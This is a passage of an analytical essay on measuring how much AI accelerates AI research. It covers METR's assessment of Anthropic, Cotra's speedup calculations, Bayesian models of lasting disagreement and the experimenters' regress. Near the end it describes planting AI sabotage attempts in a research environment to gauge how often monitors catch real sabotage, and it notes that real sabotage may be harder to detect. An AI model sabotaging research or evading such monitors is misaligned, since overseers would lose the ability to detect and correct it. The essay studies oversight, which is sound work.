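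Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

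Although this is a weakness in a safety limit, it could make perplexity useful for finding the causes of jumps in benchmark scores, if developers published the two together. A larger training run on text should improve both, but reinforcement learning or tuning to the tests could raise benchmark scores and leave perplexity almost unchanged. Comparing them might have shown how much of the Mythos Preview jump came from a larger training run on text, but it would not have shown whether a researcher or an earlier Claude model came up with the improvements.

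## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Staff surveys and benchmark scores don't show how fast AI would be improving without AI's help with the research. Some researchers estimate this by putting such measurements into a model of how research produces better AI. Two people can accept all the same measurements and still calculate different speedups because their models differ.

### The threshold and the August statement

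Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that both sides could use to define state A. The company meets it if its pace of progress doubles from its previous best and AI's automation of research plausibly explains the doubling. Cotra quotes the company's stock offering filing, where Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic had estimated that AI sped up AI research by a factor of less than two. The company also admitted to growing uncertainty in that report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best models had nearly reached the top scores on its best tests, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

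Saying only that a number is below a threshold gives little information about it. If a reader considers every speedup from 1.2 to 2.4 equally likely, being told "less than two" narrows the range to 1.2 to 2.0 and lowers the reader's average estimate from 1.8 to 1.6. The private version of the report, with its central estimate just below two, would have raised it to nearly 2. Both versions describe the same estimate accurately, but they would move the reader in opposite directions.

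METR's doubts about the August statement concerned the models of 15 July, but its separate assessment of Anthropic's pace is about October. The August figure and the later one don't contradict each other, because the true factor could have been a little under two in July and a little over two by the autumn.

### What METR measured

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the material included staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The benchmark data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and did not ask to try those models itself.

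Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers can be graded. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

| Estimate of the progress speedup | Value |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 |
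| Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The interval in the second row allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The wider range in the third row comes from changing the assumptions, particularly about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. Brinsa reports that, according to METR, most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so an analyst has to choose among them for other reasons.

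These assumptions matter more as models approach the top of the tests, which METR says they increasingly do. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 in the index's formula, a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to a capability gain of 5.3 points, the same as a rise from 50% to 63%. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, that gain represents four months of progress, but a few ambiguous questions can shift a score by two percentage points.

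Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change more plausible, and they raised the estimate from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

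The 1.4 in the last row is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the 1.9 only corrects a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are a poor guide to the real trend. Readers who prefer the first explanation will trust the 1.4 more, and those who prefer the second will trust the 1.9 more.

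The estimated speedup also depends on the comparison period. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate as one reason the true acceleration might be smaller. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was a fifth higher than the average in METR's comparison period, a speedup of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

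METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

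Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of a roughly twofold speedup to AI gives 2^0.8, or 1.74, if the causes multiply, and 1.8 if they add. Either way, AI's own contribution is less than a doubling, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on whether the policy requires AI to cause the whole doubling or only to be a plausible explanation for most of it. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, reads the policy the second way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

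Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence. Publishing it in full would therefore give outsiders more information but also more to disagree about.

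For now, readers have to treat METR's verdict itself as a signal. Suppose two readers both give a probability of 0.3 to the claim that AI has roughly doubled the pace, and both think METR would reach its verdict with probability 0.7 if the claim were true. The first puts the probability of the same verdict at 0.1 if the claim were false, and so raises the probability of the claim to 0.75. The second suspects that eleven weeks among enthusiastic staff would sway anyone, puts the probability of the verdict under a false claim at 0.35, and raises the probability of the claim only to 0.46.

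Some public evidence bears on which reader is right. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. But it has criticised the company before, writing in May that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's previous conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the evidence the company presented (METR, 2026).

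### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra asks what a doubling of overall progress implies about the researchers. The calculation has three steps, each requiring an assumption that isn't in METR's published figures.

The first step separates algorithms from computing power. A model's capability depends on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide the entire increase. Let w be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Then

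algorithmic speedup = 1 + (progress speedup − 1) / w

For a doubling of progress, this gives an algorithmic speedup of 2.5 if w is two thirds and 3 if w is one half, which matches Cotra's figure of roughly 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' plausible values for w ran from about a fifth to nine tenths, which would put the algorithmic speedup between 6 and 2.1.

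The second step separates researchers from the computing power that their experiments need. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, with equal weights:

algorithmic speedup = (labour speedup)^0.5 × (growth in experiment compute beyond its old trend)^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the second factor is 1 and the labour speedup is the square of the algorithmic speedup. An algorithmic speedup of 2 to 3 therefore requires a labour speedup of 4 to 9.

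In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year and now improve twice as fast. After six months they are 1.73 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If each improvement becomes harder in proportion to the efficiency already reached, total research effort has to be 2 × 1.73 = 3.46 times as high as on its old path, and the labour speedup has to be 3.46², or 12. If difficulty rises only with the square root of efficiency, the required speedup is about 7. Cotra's estimate for late 2026 is "maybe" 10, with substantially higher or lower values also plausible.

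### Labour against experiments

The equal weights in the second step matter most. The next table uses other weights for labour instead and leaves out the third step.

| Weight of labour | Labour speedup if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.1 | 21.2 | 38.9 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

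The same observed doubling is thus compatible with researchers being about three times as fast or nearly forty times as fast. Kwa converted a labour speedup of 2.83 into a progress speedup of 1.77, but under Cotra's assumptions the same labour speedup gives a progress speedup of only 1.3 to 1.5.

An independently measured labour speedup would help determine the weight. The nearest thing to one is an informal Slack poll in which Anthropic staff, voting with emoji, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

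Two analysts who agree that algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast could still use the poll to reach opposite conclusions about whether labour or experiments are the tighter constraint. One takes the poll's 12-fold labour speedup at face value. Since 12^0.37 is 2.5, this analyst gives labour a weight of 0.37 and concludes that experiments are the tighter constraint. The other thinks staff exaggerate 2.7-fold, so that the true labour speedup is 4.4, and gives labour a weight of 0.61. A second poll with ten times as many votes would not resolve the disagreement, because it would not show whether staff exaggerate.

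A poll that found a different level of reported gains might distinguish the two analysts' models. If reported gains doubled to 24 while exaggeration stayed the same, the first analyst would expect algorithms to improve 3.2 times as fast and the second 3.8 times. This disagreement is easier to resolve than Anna and Ben's because the two models make different predictions when the inputs change. But the test works only if exaggeration stays constant, and earlier staff surveys gave no reason to assume it would.

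Changing the formula matters even more than changing the weight. The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce experiments. An economist who doubts this might use a harmonic mean of the two inputs. A tenfold labour speedup would then make algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast researchers could at most double it. On that view, the speedup of 2.5 in Cotra's calculation is impossible, and the acceleration was not mainly due to labour.

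Davidson reasons in the opposite direction, concluding that strong versions of the bottleneck view must be wrong because progress roughly doubled when labour sped up but compute growth did not. That follows if AI's labour caused the doubling, as METR judges it did. Someone who was very confident in the bottleneck view could instead conclude that METR is wrong about the cause. Neither would be making a logical mistake, because each would be revising the bottleneck view and METR's judgement in proportion to how unsure they had been about each.

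### One assessment, several forecasts

Davidson makes this division explicit with a feedback loop in which better AI adds research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If progress has really become faster, at least one of these links must be stronger than people thought. Davidson revises the first link strongly upwards and the other two a little. A person who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should revise the third link most, since research effort must then be producing more progress than expected, as it did when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning.

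Davidson thinks the evidence makes full automation of AI research look much closer but only moderately raises the chance that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Compute for experiments could still become the bottleneck later. According to Lorica, METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

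Lifland and colleagues, who run the AI Futures Project, changed their forecasts more. They calculated that an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid AI progress. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave an even chance that AI systems good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought such systems would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

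Mowshowitz, a commentator who already expected something like this, changed his views only slightly. He points out that others were much less prepared, such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Part of this spread in reactions would exist even without uncertainty about likelihoods, because people with different priors should update by different amounts. Davidson and the AI Futures Project, by contrast, both accept METR's figures but disagree about how strongly the loop reinforces itself, which a single measured doubling does not determine.

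### Public records of optimisation

If AI had made algorithmic research several times as fast, one might expect faster progress in public contests to make algorithms more efficient. METR looked for this in a separate note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, using long-running records from seven areas with data up to August 2026. The areas included training a small language model as quickly as possible and improving the chess engine Stockfish. None of the records showed a clear change in slope.

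The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points of playing strength a year since 2013, and only one change to its main version credits a language model. Gurobi's software for scheduling and planning problems gained 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases. An AI system set the newest acknowledged record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23% from 2.59 seconds, but earlier human improvements were often as large.

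AI had clearly made a difference in other fields. Developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of those. METR called the lack of a similar change in optimisation "somewhat of a puzzle". It suggested that people might have spent far more money on finding vulnerabilities, optimisation might be harder for language models, the data might be worse, or AI companies might be keeping their discoveries secret.

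How strongly these flat records count against a large speedup depends on how likely they would be if AI were greatly speeding up work inside the companies. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both start with a probability of 0.5 that it is, and both give flat public records a probability of 0.8 if it is not. The optimist thinks companies would spend their computing power on their own models and publish little, so gives flat records a probability of 0.5 even if the speedup is large. The sceptic expects such powerful tools to leak into public contests, so gives them 0.15. After seeing the flat records, the optimist's probability of a large speedup falls to 0.38 and the sceptic's to 0.16. The two sides disagree here about what they would see if AI helped a lot, whereas with Anthropic's staff reports they mostly disagreed about what they would see if it helped only a little.

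### Testing research skill directly

Researchers could avoid some of these conversions by giving AI systems research to do and comparing the results with people's. METR's note on discovery warns that such tests are hard to interpret. The outcome depends on which problems the testers choose and how much computing power the model can use. It can also be unclear how much of the work came from the model rather than from the software around it or human experts. A model may also have seen the answer in training, so a published method can serve as a clean test only for models trained before it was published.

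Suppose a sound test showed that an AI system chose experiments so well that it needed only half as much computing power as human experts to reach the same result. This would affect Cotra's second step, because needing half as much computing power is equivalent to having twice as much. An algorithmic speedup of 2.5 would then require a labour speedup of about 3.1 (6.25/2) instead of 6.25. This assumes that Anthropic's researchers would otherwise choose experiments no better than the experts in the test, and that they let the AI choose.

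A system that is good at choosing the next experiment on a well-defined problem could still be poor at finding a new approach. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". How much a test should change an estimate of the overall speedup therefore depends on how much progress comes from the kind of work it measures. People who think AI advances mainly through many small improvements will give more weight to tests of choosing experiments, and less to tests of invention, than people who think it depends on a few new methods.

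## How well the theory fits AI evidence, and what would restore agreement

Acemoglu and colleagues proved their results for a model in which the state never changes, one unchanging process produces an endless series of signals, and each observer knows the other's prior and likelihoods. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI. Some of the mismatches make lasting disagreement less likely than the theorems suggest, and others make it more likely.

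### Few signals and a moving state

The theory's strangest result is that two people who are nearly sure what the signals mean can still end up far apart. This takes about thirty signals to appear in the 2016 article's illustration. A company that releases five major models a year would need six years to produce that many, so the scarcity of releases makes this kind of disagreement less likely.

Having little evidence does less to limit disagreement when doubts about that evidence are large, as is more typical in the AI dispute. Anna and Ben, who expected different amounts of exaggeration in company reports, had already reached about three quarters of their final gap after ten reports. Some AI evidence, such as Anthropic's complete count of merged code, also has no sampling noise.

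The theorems also treat the state θ as fixed, but AI's contribution to research has probably grown since 2024. Suppose the company reports averaged a sixteenfold speedup instead of fourfold. With the same starting beliefs as before, Anna would estimate 9.8 times and Ben 3.4 times, a wider gap than their earlier 3.25 and 1.68, because Ben attributes half of any surprise to exaggeration and Anna only a fifth. However, Ben's probability that the speedup is more than twofold would rise from 0.24 to 0.98, and Anna would be sure of it in either case. A growing speedup can therefore end a dispute over whether it exceeds a threshold while widening the dispute over its size.

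### Signals from a process that changes

The signals in the model are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Suppose ten companies publish surveys each year, and three report large gains in the first year, five in the second and seven in the third. An observer who treats the surveys as exchangeable pools all thirty, finds that half were positive, and expects about five of the next ten to be positive. An observer who sees a trend in the same data expects nine, so the two disagree even about the next signals.

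The economist Mordecai Kurz (1994), in *On rational belief equilibria*, studied people in this position. They have a long record of the past and agree on the frequencies in it, but they don't know whether the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same over time. Each person gives some probability, λ, to its being stationary, and has a theory about what is unusual at present. The forecast combines the two:

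forecast = λ × (forecast from the long-run record) + (1 − λ) × (forecast from the person's own theory)

Suppose a capability index has gained an average of 4 points per major model. One analyst sets λ at 0.8 and thinks AI assistance will make the next gain 9 points, so forecasts 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5. Another sets λ at 0.5 and thinks the tests are nearly exhausted and will show a gain of only 1, so forecasts 2.5. Kurz requires each theory to fit the long-run record, so the first analyst must expect some other gains to be below 4. This requirement still allows very unusual forecasts. In Kurz's example, an investor who expects the Dow Jones index to fall by more than 500 points in the first week of October in each of the next ten years need not be irrational, because past data can't reject the belief. Kurz, Jin and Motolese (2005) explain that the economy goes through structural breaks, so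 people have a record of averages but don't know the true process.

Non-stationarity therefore makes lasting disagreement more likely and extends it to forecasts, on which the observers in the 2016 article eventually agree but Kurz's may not. The one advantage of disagreeing about forecasts is that the two analysts can compare theirs, 5 and 2.5 points, with the next model's score, although a single score would be weak evidence against either theory.

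AI evidence is less orderly than Kurz's economy, where frequencies settle down in the long run. Benchmarks soon saturate, and according to Chan and colleagues, all of Anthropic's tests of cyber skills had done so by Claude Opus 4.6. Each replacement has its own unknown bias, and experience with the old test may be a poor guide to it. People therefore never accumulate the record that would make their doubts thin-tailed.

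### What the observers know about each other

The theory assumes that observers know each other's models, but their lasting disagreement doesn't depend on this. In Lemma 1, each person's final belief depends only on that person's own prior and densities, so Clara and Omar would end up just as far apart if neither had heard of the other. They need to know each other's models only to predict the gap, and they put off trading the asset because they predicted it.

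In the AI dispute, people seldom state their likelihoods, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from one side having information the other lacks. If they started from a common prior, talking could remove that part. Liang gives an example with nine equally probable states, in which two people want to know whether the state is 3 or 4. Bob has learned that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he announces a probability of 1/3. Carly has learned that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so she announces 1/2. Bob then repeats 1/3. Carly knew that he had learned either that the state was 1, 2 or 3, or that it was 4, 5 or 6. If he had learned that it was 4, 5 or 6, her announcement would have shown him that it was 4, and he would have moved to 1. Since he didn't, she concludes that it is 1, 2 or 3 and moves to 1/3 as well.

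People who exchange only probabilities can also agree too early. In another of Liang's examples, there are four equally probable states, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. One person learns that the state is 1 or 2, and the other learns that it is 1 or 3. Both announce a probability of 1/2, and neither learns anything from the other's announcement. If they had shared their evidence instead, they would have known that the state is 1 and the event is certain.

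Because people do not know each other's models, today's disagreement is a poor guide to how much would last. Talking would end the disagreement that comes from private information, but not the disagreement that comes from different priors.

### When the dispute is about a definition

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI research has "accelerated", as the companies' safety policies show. Chan and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy that set the threshold at two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is a model that gives each researcher as much help, relative to 2024, as a very good mid-career engineer would. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress and OpenAI's concerns labour, so a company could easily meet one without meeting the other.

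The reference period matters too. METR estimated that Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period came after the 1.95-fold acceleration that Ho and colleagues found across the industry. Relative to the pace before that acceleration, the speedup would be about 1.95 × 1.9 = 3.7. This product is only rough because the two figures come from different scales and sets of models, but it shows that "about twice as fast" and "nearly four times as fast" could describe the same progress.

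No amount of data would settle a disagreement of this kind, but the people involved could end it quickly by agreeing on a definition. Such a disagreement makes the dispute look more persistent than the theory would imply.

### Shared limits and shared experience

One way to restore agreement is for both observers to rule out the same possibilities. Suppose Anna and Ben were both certain that companies never understate their gains and never exaggerate them more than twofold. The reported fourfold speedup would then imply a true speedup between twofold and fourfold. They might still disagree about the exact figure, but they would agree that it was at least twofold. This is the common support condition of Theorem 6 applied to a threshold.

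Nobody has good grounds for such a limit on exaggeration. The 1.5-fold exaggeration in METR's 2025 trial doesn't rule out a larger one at Anthropic, where the people and tools are different. If Ben gives even a small probability to more than twofold exaggeration, he can no longer be certain that the speedup is at least twofold, and his final belief depends on how he spreads that probability.

Anna and Ben would also reach agreement if their doubts about the evidence were thin-tailed and their expectations of it were similar. A shared record of past errors would create both conditions. If independent researchers had checked ten earlier company surveys against measured work, Anna and Ben would have similar expectations of the eleventh. For staff reports of AI speedups, the closest thing to such a record is METR's one trial, whose method no longer works.

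### An audit for Anna and Ben

Evidence about the instrument is more direct. After unlimited reports, Anna and Ben both know that the speedup and the bias add up to 2 in base-2 logarithms. Now suppose auditors time a random sample of the work that staff reported on, and find that staff exaggerate by a factor of about 1.5, which is a bias of 0.6. If both observers accept the figure as exact, then

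speedup = 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, or about 2.6 times

This calculation uses neither observer's prior, so Anna and Ben would reach 1.4 whatever their starting views, as long as neither had ruled it out.

A second signal with its own unknown bias doesn't have this effect. Suppose unlimited data of another kind, such as estimates from code output, also point to a fourfold speedup. Anna thinks this source is also roughly unbiased, and Ben thinks it also exaggerates about twofold, each with the same uncertainty as before. There are three unknowns (the speedup and two biases) but only two totals. Comparing the totals shows that the two biases are equal, but not how large they are.

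| Evidence in addition to unlimited reports | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Gap in base-2 logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 times | 1.68 times | 0.95 |
| A second signal with its own unknown bias | 3.56 times | 1.78 times | 1.00 |
| An audit of the bias, with a standard error of 0.3 | 3.02 times | 2.19 times | 0.46 |
| An audit of the bias, with a standard error of 0.1 | 2.73 times | 2.55 times | 0.10 |
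| An exact audit of the bias | 2.64 times | 2.64 times | 0 |

The second signal makes both observers more confident and moves them slightly further apart. Even a rough audit halves the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that letting people choose what information to collect doesn't remove the basic problem unless their choices restore identification, as the audit does.

Scientists often trust a result because different instruments agree on it, which is reasonable when nobody expects the instruments' errors to point in the same direction. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that if several kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots in a cell, it would be a preposterous coincidence for all of them to be wrong in the same way. If Ben thought each source was as likely to understate as to exaggerate, with the same standard deviation of 0.5, his gap with Anna would be 0.45 after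 one source and 0.10 after ten independent ones. But he expects all of them to exaggerate, so their agreement doesn't surprise him. He has some reason to expect this, because staff surveys, code counts and internal benchmarks from one company share the same staff and incentives.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenters' regress

The audit works only because both observers accept it. If Ben suspected that staff work differently when they are timed, the audit would be one more signal with an unknown bias. The sociologist Harry Collins identified this problem in physics and called it the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises the idea that a correct outcome is one obtained with a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron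 Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes Collins's view that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedures breaks the circle.

Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in the early 1970s to have detected gravitational waves. General relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off such waves, but they are extremely weak. Weber looked for the tiny vibrations they would cause in a large mass. Noise also makes the mass vibrate, so he had to show that there were more strong pulses than noise alone would produce. Six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber's detector was reacting to something else or the others were not sensitive enough, and nobody could tell which detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves to detect.

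In Bayesian terms, no one knew how likely the six experiments were to miss real waves. A supporter of Weber might start with a probability of 0.8 that the waves are real. He might also think there is an even chance that the critics' method cannot detect real waves, and that if it can, each experiment has a 90% chance of detecting them. Six failures would lower his probability that the waves are real to 0.67. Sixty failures would leave it at 0.67, because after the first few he is nearly sure that either the method cannot detect waves or there are none. But if a test of the method first lowered his probability that it cannot detect waves from 0.5 to 0.05, the same six failures would lower his probability that the waves are real to 0.17.

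The critics did carry out such a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which presents Allan Franklin's side of the argument, they sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and found that they could detect the pulses but Weber's method of analysis could not. Weber suggested that real waves produced longer pulses, which his method was better at finding. The critics then used his method to search their own data for long pulses, and still found nothing. They also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's results. A programming error had produced false coincidences between Weber's two detectors, and he had reported coincidences in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. By 1975, according to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus that his claim was unsubstantiated, though he continued to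 defend it.

Franklin concludes that calibration and these other checks gave physicists good reasons to reject the claim without circularity. Collins replies that calibration need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have rejected the test by denying that an electrostatic pulse resembles a gravitational wave, and so defended his case for longer. In the invented example, the supporter would then have kept his even odds that the method was blind and stayed at 0.67. Collins thinks the evidence didn't force the critics' conclusion, but he doesn't think they were irrational.

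Both have a point, and their later writing narrows the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin accepts that the case is unusual, since physicists can usually see that a calibration signal is a fair substitute for the real one. In a joint chapter, Franklin and Collins say they still disagree about historical method and what particular scientists intended, rather than about deep principle. They also recall Collins's earlier study of a researcher who struggled to copy a certain laser. The circle was easily broken in that case because everyone agreed that a working laser of that type could vaporise concrete.

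Calibration ends a dispute to the extent that both sides accept the substitute. In AI research, timed tasks stand in for ordinary research, and a sceptic or an optimist could reject the comparison, as Weber might have rejected the calibration pulses. A few claims about AI may have a test as plain as vaporising concrete. If a system built a better successor without human help, nobody could deny that it was able to. But the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research has no such test, because it depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI.

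### Which proposed metrics measure the instrument

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research. Some measure an instrument, but most only add signals. This table lists six of the 14, each with a second cause that would produce the same change in the metric.

| Metric | Change that would suggest automation | Another cause of the same change |
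|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of research skill | Higher scores | Test questions in the training data |
| Staff estimates of their own gains | Larger reported gains | The novelty of the tools |
| Computation needed to reach a fixed score | A faster fall | Better training data |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people | Funding cycles or a change of strategy |
| Share of computing used by the company's own AI systems | A larger share | Changes in outside demand |
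| Computing's share of research spending | A larger share | Bigger training runs |

The number of researchers is the hardest signal to interpret, because either a rise or a fall could be a sign of automation. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable until automation is complete, so a company that is automating quickly might hire more of them. An observer is in the same position as the university president who doesn't know what to make of 2,000 articles in one journal.

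The metric closest to the audit is a controlled comparison, in which researchers would give the same tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If the participants also estimated their own gains, as METR's developers did, the difference between estimated and measured gains would be the bias Anna and Ben disagree about. Chan and colleagues warn that the result would depend on the choice of tasks and the participants' skill, and that differences between participants would make it hard to compare trials over time. An audit from early 2026 might therefore be a poor guide to exaggeration a year later.

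Software that records how researchers divide their time would test a different instrument, the conversion from code output to speedup. Kwa reached the figure of 2.83 by assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. If it had taken 30%, an eightfold rise in code would imply a speedup of 8^0.3, or 1.9, and if it had taken 70%, 8^0.7, or 4.3. An optimist and a sceptic who now argue about this share could look it up if a company had kept such records before 2025. Records that begin now can't show the earlier share, but they would show whether staff have moved from coding to reviewing what AI writes. They would miss any thinking done away from a screen.

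Another proposal closely resembles the pulses in the gravitational-wave detectors, although it concerns oversight, not speed. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a controlled copy of its research environment, and count how many attempts its monitors caught. This would make another metric, the number of real incidents the monitors catch, much easier to interpret. If the monitors caught 40% of the planted attempts and 8 real ones, the best estimate of the real total would be 20. Without the planted attempts, 8 incidents could mean that the AI systems are well behaved or that the monitors are poor. Collins's objection applies here too, since planted sabotage may be easier to notice than real sabotage.

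Companies are likely to adopt the less useful metrics first. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys and tests of research skill as the most straightforward ways to compare progress in safety and capabilities research, and say controlled comparisons need significantly more effort. A company that started with the easy metrics would give optimists and sceptics more figures of the kind they already interpret differently.

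Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys under standard protocols. This would bring Anna and Ben into agreement only if both could see the outsiders' methods. Otherwise, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, they would have to decide how far to trust the auditor.
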